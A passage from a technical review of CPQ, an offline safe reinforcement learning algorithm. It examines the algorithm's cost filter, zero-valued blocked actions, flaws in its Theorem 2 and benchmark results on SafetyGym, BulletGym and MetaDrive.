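For cost, the cautious equivalent of step 4 would be to take the higher of two estimates. If two cost critics estimated an action's cost at 8 and 13, and the limit were 10, using the lower estimate would classify the action as safe. CPQ trains only one cost critic, so it doesn't have to choose between estimates.

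The policy's learning rate is $10^{-5}$, a hundredth of the critics', which gives the critics time to adjust as the policy changes. They need this time because the set of actions that pass the filter also changes during training. The cost critic's estimates usually start close to zero, so almost every action passes at first. The estimates then rise over many backups, and the filter begins to exclude some of the actions that helped train the reward critic earlier.

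The filter is also the reward critic's main protection against unfamiliar actions, because nothing else in the training loop specifically lowers their reward values. If the detector misses an action that the data do not cover and the cost critic gives it a low cost, the backup and the policy update will use even a greatly inflated reward estimate for it.

### Zero as the value of a blocked action

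Xu and colleagues describe zero as a pessimistic estimate. This is true only if reward values are never negative, and their problem definition restricts rewards to between 0 and some maximum. Liu and colleagues make a similar assumption about values. The CPQ paper does not discuss what happens when this assumption fails, but its formulas show that the filter would then favor actions judged unsafe over safe actions with negative values.

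Subtracting 10 from every reward in a task that never ends lowers each value by 100 when $\gamma=0.9$. The best policy stays the same because every policy loses the same amount. But in the three-action example, the steady action is now worth $-50$ while the two blocked actions still count as 0, so the policy scores highest by abandoning the only action within the limit.

This could happen in practice. HalfCheetah, the running robot, is one of the three tasks in the CPQ paper. Kumar and colleagues recorded failed runs on it with negative returns, so some of its rewards must be negative. A policy that mostly runs forward may never encounter the problem, but it could arise in any task that penalizes energy use or time.

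Adding a constant to make all rewards positive avoids the reversal, but it also changes how strongly the filter acts. If every reward in the original example rises by 10, the steady action has a value of 150 and a blocked action still has a value of 0, so any probability left on blocked actions lowers the policy's expected value by three times as much as before. Two reward scales that describe the same task can therefore produce different policies. Shifting the rewards has the same effect with Liu and colleagues' dead end, because its value also stays at zero.

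### States where nothing passes

If every action in a state has an estimated cost above the limit, the policy's objective there is always zero. Actions with costs of 11 and 80 score the same, so the policy gets no gradient toward the lower-cost one. Its behavior in that state depends on its initialization and on what the network has learned in similar states. The Lagrangian method does better here because a higher cost always lowers its objective.

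When the cost critic blocks every action in a state, learning also suffers in earlier states. The backup into the blocked state reduces to the immediate reward $r$, so the reward critic cannot distinguish routes through it that lead to high reward from those that do not. If the cost critic blocks nearly everything, the policy hardly learns at all, which may explain why CPQ earns almost no reward on some benchmark tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has the same limit, since the algorithm stays at its initialization if the filter is too strict. They suggest checking how often the finished policy's actions pass the filter on the dataset's states, and loosening the filter if the share is too small. The same check would take little computation for CPQ.

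The objective can also be flat where safe actions do exist, depending on how CPQ computes the gradient. The paper specifies only that it uses policy gradient. A common way to train a bell-curve policy is to sample an action and measure how the critic's value changes when the action changes slightly. A blocked action and its blocked neighbors all have a value of zero, so the action contributes no gradient. Suppose actions below 0.5 pass and reward rises with the action. A sample at 0.4 pulls the policy upward and a sample at 0.6 does nothing to pull it back, so the policy can drift past 0.5 and stall there. An estimator that raises the probability of each action in proportion to its value would avoid this problem, because it uses the values themselves, which are zero at 0.6 and positive at 0.4.

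### One limit for every state

CPQ is meant to limit the expected cost of a whole episode from its start. Its filter instead compares the remaining cost with $l$ in every state, which can be too strict or too lenient.

CPQ is too strict when costs vary by chance. Suppose half of all episodes begin in a state where the lowest achievable cost is 4, and the other half in a state where it is 14. The average is 9, which is within a limit of 10. But CPQ blocks every action in the second state, which makes the policy's objective flat there. The policy may then end up with behavior that costs 40 in that state, which would raise the average to 22.

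It is too lenient later in an episode, because the filter takes no account of what the agent has already spent. Consider a task with two decisions, $\gamma=0.9$ and the same limit of 10:

| Where | Action | Immediate cost | Reward | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Toll road | 8 | 0 | Junction |
| Start | Detour | 0 | 5 | End |
| Junction | Careful | 1 | 20 | End |
| Junction | Hasty | 9 | 50 | End |

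The toll road followed by the careful action costs $8+0.9\times1=8.9$ and earns $0.9\times20=18$. But at the junction, the hasty action's cost of 9 is within the limit and it earns more, so CPQ's policy learns to choose it. This raises the toll road's estimated cost to $8+0.9\times9=16.1$, so CPQ blocks the toll road, takes the detour and earns 5. If there were no detour, the agent would have to take the toll road and incur a cost of 16.1, even though a plan costing 8.9 was available.

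A Lagrangian method with one weight for the whole task would not settle on that plan either, because the plan's two choices require incompatible weights. At the junction, the careful action outscores the hasty one only if the weight is above $30/8=3.75$. At the start, the toll road followed by the careful action outscores the detour only if the weight is below $13/8.9\approx1.46$. One remedy is to include the remaining budget in the state, so that the policy can act differently at the junction after using 8 of it.

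### Theorem 2

Xu and colleagues' second theorem concerns the policy that training ends with. It assumes that the squared error left by each round of backups is at most $\delta$. For every state in the dataset, as the number of rounds $k$ grows, it then asserts

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\hat V_c^k\le l,\qquad \lim_{k\to\infty}\big|V_r^*-\hat V_r^k\big|\le\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,G(\epsilon)\sqrt{\delta},$$

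$$G(\epsilon)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}}+\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{g(\epsilon)}}.$$

Here $\hat V_c^k$ and $\hat V_r^k$ are the policy's estimated cost and reward, and $V_r^*$ is the reward of the best safe policy the data support. The coverage threshold $\epsilon$ comes from Theorem 1, and $g(\epsilon)$ is the smallest frequency in the data of any state the learned policy visits.

The cost half of the theorem applies to the cost critic's estimate, not the cost the agent will incur. The difference is harmless in the idealized setting of Theorem 1, where the estimate never falls below the true cost, but this isn't guaranteed for a neural network trained on a finite dataset. The inequality follows from the policy objective only if every state has at least one passing action, though Xu and colleagues say it follows easily. It fails on the toll road without the detour, where the estimated cost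 at the start is 16.1.

The reward half of the theorem fails on the version with the detour. If the critics are exact tables, $\delta$ is zero and the theorem implies no gap, yet CPQ earns 5 where a safe plan earns 18. The proof in the appendix assumes that every action of the best safe policy passes the filter, but the filter uses the cost of continuing with the current policy, under which the toll road costs 16.1 rather than 8.9. The appendix also substitutes $\delta$ for a term that measures how far the best safe policy's values are from satisfying the current policy's backup, and better-trained critics would not remove that term. Liu and colleagues keep a comparable term separate in their bound for Q-iteration and concede that it is not always small.

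Even where the assumptions hold, the bound is too loose to be very informative about a real policy. The factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^3$ is about 4 million with $\gamma=0.99$, and about 32 million with the 0.995 that Xu and colleagues use in their experiments. Suppose rewards are at most 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, so no value can exceed 100. Even if the second term of $G(\epsilon)$ is zero, the bound falls below 100 only when $\delta$ is less than about $6\times10^{-8}$. The cubic factor is standard for this kind of analysis, and Liu and colleagues have it too.

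Such bounds are more useful for showing what the error depends on, but the dependence on $\epsilon$ is wrong here because of a mistake in the appendix. Theorem 3, an intermediate result, limits how far the learned policy's states can stray from the data. Its statement contains a factor of $\epsilon$, but its proof gives $1-\epsilon$, as does the corresponding bound for BEAR by Kumar and colleagues. The incorrect factor carries through to $G(\epsilon)$. As printed, the coverage term vanishes as $\epsilon$ approaches zero for any fixed $g(\epsilon)$, which would mean that the most permissive filter gives the best guarantee. With $1-\epsilon$ instead, the term shrinks as $\epsilon$ approaches 1, where the filter allows the policy to differ least from the data.

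## How CPQ performs in tests

CPQ outperformed every method it was compared with in the paper that introduced it. On the larger benchmark that most later work uses, it usually either exceeds the cost limit or gets almost no reward. Imitating the safe episodes in the dataset works better there.

### The original experiment

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots rewarded for moving forward: Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The cost at each step is the torque applied, and the discounted total cost must not exceed 30. With their discount factor of 0.995, a steady cost of 0.15 per step reaches this limit. For each robot, they trained a safe policy with constrained policy optimization (CPO), an online algorithm designed to keep cost within a limit, and an unsafe policy with PPO, a standard algorithm that does not take cost into account. Each dataset contains 2 million transitions,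 half from each policy.

The tests compared CPQ with four baselines. BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian are versions of the naive approach. CBPL (constrained batch policy learning) also learns from fixed data, but assumes that the behavior policy explored widely. BC-Safe imitates only the safe half of the data.

CPQ earned the most reward within the cost limit. BCQ-Lagrangian did better than BEAR-Lagrangian, though its learning curves oscillated, and CBPL diverged on all three robots. CPQ also worked under other cost limits when Xu and colleagues retrained it for them.

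These results appear only as training curves, so the size of CPQ's lead is hard to judge. The main text also has no ablation, which would remove one part of the algorithm at a time to show how much the detector, the raised costs and the filter each contribute.

The setup also suits CPQ. Torque depends only on the action, and every transition records it, so the cost critic can learn the immediate cost of each recorded action directly from the data. CPO also trained the safe policy with the same limit of 30 that CPQ has to meet, so half the data shows how to meet it.

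### The DSRL benchmark

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test of CPQ in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They released DSRL, a set of 38 datasets, and OSRL, a library of algorithms to run on them. OSRL's CPQ is a separate implementation from the code Xu and colleagues published.

Of the 38 tasks, 21 come from SafetyGym, where robots navigate around obstacles or run under a speed limit. Eight come from BulletGym, which has similar tasks with shorter episodes, and nine come from the driving simulator MetaDrive. Liu and colleagues trained each algorithm on each task with three cost limits and three random seeds. The limits were 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGym, and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere.

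Rewards and costs are normalized. A reward of 0 equals the lowest episode reward recorded for the task, and 1 equals the highest. Normalized cost is the cost per episode divided by the limit, so a value above 1 is a violation. The algorithms were tuned by running trained policies in the simulator, which someone with only a dataset cannot do, so the scores are closer to what each algorithm can achieve than to what a user should expect.

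The table shows the average reward and cost for CPQ, BC-Safe and the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT). CDT is a sequence model that predicts actions from recent history and a target reward and cost.

| Tasks | CPQ reward / cost | BC-Safe reward / cost | CDT reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 1.06 |
| BulletGym | 0.33 / 1.12 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 1.04 |
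| MetaDrive | −0.06 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.42 / 0.80 |

Averages across tasks can hide a mixture of reckless and overcautious policies, so it helps to count tasks as well. A recount of the full results gives:

| Algorithm | Tasks with average cost within the limit | Of these, tasks with reward above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 31 | 26 |
| CDT | 21 | 20 |
| CPQ | 20 | 6 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 14 | 5 |
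| BCQ-Lagrangian | 8 | 8 |

CPQ satisfies the safety constraint on more tasks than either version of the naive approach, but on most of those extra tasks its policy does almost nothing useful. If a policy must also earn a reward above 0.1, which is a low bar, CPQ succeeds on about as many tasks as either version.

The comparison with BC-Safe is worse for CPQ, because the argument for CPQ is that discarding unsafe data sacrifices reward. BC-Safe discards the unsafe data and still gets more reward than CPQ on average in all three groups. CPQ fails here because of how it uses the unsafe data. The data do seem useful, since CDT learns from them and gets more reward than BC-Safe, with average costs close to the limit.

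SafetyGym includes the three robots from the original experiment, but the cost is for speeding instead of torque. CPQ's reward and cost are 0.14 and 2.11 on Hopper, 0.29 and 0.74 on HalfCheetah, and 0.04 and 0.21 on Walker2d. BC-Safe has higher reward and lower cost on all three; on HalfCheetah, its reward is 0.88 and its cost is 0.54.

Each score is an average over the three limits, so a score within the limit can still include episodes that exceeded it. On PointCircle1, CPQ's average cost is 0.75 but the standard deviation across episodes is 1.86, which is possible only if some episodes went well over the limit. The averaging can also make a policy look worse than it is. Under limits of 20, 40 and 80, a policy with a cost of 40 per episode scores 2, 1 and 0.5, for an average of 1.17, although it complies with two of the three limits.

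### Policies unlike anything in the data

CPQ's best and worst results are far apart. On BulletGym's CarCircle, where a car has to drive around a circle without leaving a safe zone, CPQ gets a reward of 0.71 and a cost of 0.33. On SafetyGym's CarButton2, where a car has to reach buttons among obstacles, it gets a reward of 0.37 and a cost of 12.51.

Under at least one cost limit, CPQ's policy on CarButton2 must have had a higher cost than any episode it learned from. No episode in that dataset has a cost above 300. A policy with a cost of 300 under every limit would have cost scores of 15, 7.5 and 3.75, for an average of 8.75, but CPQ averaged 12.51. The same calculation for CarButton1 gives a maximum average of 7.3, and CPQ scored 9.66. Imitating the entire CarButton2 dataset, including the unsafe episodes, gives a cost score of only 1.24.

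The cost filter failed here, possibly because the detector missed unfamiliar actions and the cost critic gave them low cost estimates. The result doesn't prove this explanation, because a policy can also exceed the recorded costs by repeating familiar but dangerous actions more often than any recorded episode did.

On all nine MetaDrive tasks, CPQ's reward is below zero, which means it earns less than the worst recorded drive. Its cost is close to zero. Either a car that barely moves or a cost critic that blocks nearly every action would produce such scores.

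### Errors in the cost estimates

Liu and colleagues found that CPQ and the other Q-learning algorithms were sometimes unsafe and sometimes too cautious, which they attribute to errors in the cost estimates. If a critic underestimates cost, the constraint barely restricts the policy, and if it overestimates cost, the policy becomes too cautious.

The explanation fits CPQ well, since even a small error can change the result of its pass-or-fail check. But Liu and colleagues don't compare the critics' estimates with the costs the policies actually incurred, so they don't show how large the errors were or where they came from.

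When the datasets had fewer episodes, most algorithms had higher costs, and CPQ and BCQ-Lagrangian were noticeably sensitive to the reduction. But a shortage of data can't explain the contrast between CarButton2 and CarCircle, because CarButton2 has 3,755 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, or as many as 3.8 million transitions, while CarCircle has at most 435,000 transitions.

Another test used data in which up to 10% of the high-cost episodes were relabeled as having high reward and low cost. In SafetyGym, CPQ's reward fell substantially and its cost rose. The rise in cost is easy to explain. The relabeled actions are in the data, so the detector should not flag them, and their false labels train the cost critic to treat them as safe. The fall in reward is harder to explain.

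Episode length may also affect CPQ's performance. SafetyGym has two versions of the car-and-circle task, defined almost the same way as BulletGym's but with longer episodes and finer time steps. CPQ gets a reward of 0.02 and a cost of 2.29 on one version, and 0.44 and 2.69 on the other, compared with 0.71 and 0.33 in BulletGym. Liu and colleagues suggest that shorter episodes make training easier. This is plausible for CPQ because its cost critic has to propagate costs back one step at a time, but Liu and colleagues did not vary episode length on its own.

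### Differences that nobody has isolated

CPQ's results on DSRL could differ from those in the original experiment for several other reasons. The DSRL datasets combine data from many policies, trained with different algorithms and cost limits, while the original experiment used data from only two. Most of the costs in DSRL depend on where the robot is or how fast it moves, so they may come long after the action that caused them.

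DSRL also used different training settings from the original experiments. Its policy learning rate was a tenth of the critics' instead of a hundredth, which gives the critics less time to adjust. Training lasted 100,000 to 200,000 steps instead of 500,000. Running CPQ with the original settings on the DSRL data would show how much these differences matter.

Another possible source of error is the limit itself. DSRL states it as an undiscounted sum over an episode, but CPQ's cost critic estimates a discounted sum, so an implementation has to convert one into the other. The benchmark paper does not describe how its version of CPQ does this. FSRL, the companion library for online algorithms, uses the following formula in its code for an algorithm called CVPO:

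$$l_{\text{discounted}}=l_{\text{episode}}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{(1-\gamma)\,T},$$

where $T$ is the maximum number of steps in an episode. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $T=1000$, an episode limit of 40 becomes a discounted limit of 4. An implementation that skipped the conversion would allow about ten times the intended cost, although this would not explain the timid policies on MetaDrive.

The formula is exact only if costs are spread evenly over the episode. Suppose a robot is about to have ten collisions in a row, each with a cost of 1, and none afterward. The episode's total cost is 10, a quarter of the limit, but the discounted cost just before the collisions is about 9.6. CPQ would block the action even though the total is within the limit. Any test of CPQ with an episode limit has this problem, no matter how accurate the critic is.

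### Results in later papers

Papers from 2026 still use CPQ as a baseline, and their results conflict on many tasks. Hu and colleagues tested it on all 38 DSRL tasks with a cost limit of 10. Its average reward and cost were 0.24 and 3.45 in SafetyGym, 0.39 and 0.29 in BulletGym, and −0.05 and 0.10 in MetaDrive. Counted as before, CPQ stayed within the limit on 27 tasks, with a reward above 0.1 on 13 of them. This is better than in the original benchmark, despite the stricter limit. Part of the improvement may come from their rule of reporting the configuration with the highest reward among those within the limit.

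Hu and colleagues write that they ran all the baselines themselves, but CPQ's results on the four Button tasks match the 2024 benchmark to the last digit, including the 0.37 and 12.51 on CarButton2. New runs with a different cost limit would be very unlikely to reproduce those numbers, so the Button results are almost certainly copied. They account for about two fifths of CPQ's average cost in SafetyGym, so that average is not a reliable measure of how CPQ performs with a cost limit of 10.

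Haroon and Fleming (2026) independently tested CPQ in *Certified Safety Curation*, retraining it in their own codebase on 15 SafetyGym tasks with limits of 20 or 25. CPQ stayed within the limit on four tasks, but its reward collapsed on three of them. On Walker2d, for instance, it earned 33, while imitating the whole dataset earned 2,698. CPQ was both safe and useful only on PointGoal1. BC-Safe stayed within the limit on 12 tasks and CDT on five.

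The normalized costs from the three papers show which results are stable:

| Task | Liu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Haroon and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Walker2d | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Ant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PointCircle1 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 1.22 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 2.56 | 2.08 |
| Hopper | 2.11 | 0.00 | 4.66 |
| Swimmer | 2.66 | 11.58 | 0.01 |

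Different limits explain some of the variation, but they can hardly explain a change from 11.58 to 0.01 on Swimmer. A single published score for CPQ is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on a given task, and beating CPQ in one table is weak evidence that a new method is better.

Haroon and Fleming also found extreme costs on the Button tasks. On CarButton2, they measured a normalized cost of 18.41 with a limit of 25, or about 460 per episode. This is again far above the dataset's maximum of 300, so the failure is not limited to OSRL's code.

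CPQ's perfect safety record on Ant is less impressive given its reward, which was exactly −3,000 in every one of Haroon and Fleming's runs. The standard Ant reward gives 1 point per step for staying upright and subtracts half the sum of the squared motor commands. A robot that runs all eight motors at full strength without going anywhere therefore gets −3 per step, or −3,000 over 1,000 steps, so the policy has probably become stuck at the extremes of its action range. CPQ also gives blocked actions a value of zero, which makes them look attractive when rewards are this negative. But BEAR-Lagrangian, which has no such filter, received the same score on this task in the 2024 benchmark, so the zero value is probably not the whole explanation.

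### How later methods handle cost

FISOR, the diffusion method by Zheng and colleagues, classifies a state by whether any policy could stay safe from there, so it avoids CPQ's mistake in the toll-road example. But FISOR is designed to avoid all violations, so it can't use a cost allowance where that would earn the most reward. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, it stayed within the limit on 33 of the 38 tasks, with a reward above 0.1 on 25 of them.

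Hu and colleagues' own method, QPT, uses a filter much like CPQ's, but at deployment rather than in training. A transformer trained mainly to imitate the data proposes several actions, and QPT picks the one with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost fits the remaining budget. The budget shrinks as the episode incurs costs, whereas CPQ applies the full limit at every state. Because the proposed actions come from a model that imitates the data, QPT needs no separate detector for unfamiliar actions. It met the limit on all 38 tasks, and its average reward was higher than BC-Safe's in all three groups. QPT is less cautious than CPQ in one respect, because it trains two cost critics and uses the lower estimate in its backups, the optimistic choice that Xu and colleagues avoided.

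QPT can also follow a new cost limit without retraining, whereas CPQ needs a new training run for each limit. Constraint-conditioned actor-critic (CCAC), from 2025, also aims to handle new limits without retraining. It models how the data's states and actions relate to the limit, and uses this relationship to regularize both the critics and the policy.

Haroon and Fleming question whether an algorithm should filter individual actions. Their method scores whole episodes for safety, keeps the best ones and imitates them. In their experiments, methods of this kind stayed within the limit on 11 to 13 of the 15 tasks, compared with two to five for CPQ and the other methods that optimize a policy directly. They argue that avoiding a hazard takes a sequence of actions, and that evaluating each step separately breaks up the sequence. To support this, they tested a method that reweights single transitions,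 replacing its learned cost estimates with the exact costs. It still exceeded the limit on most of the tasks they tried.

That experiment did not include CPQ's filter, which uses long-run cost estimates and blocks actions outright, but it suggests that a more accurate cost critic might not be enough to fix CPQ. QPT's results are evidence against this, because QPT also uses estimated costs to evaluate single actions, though only after a model trained on whole sequences has proposed them.
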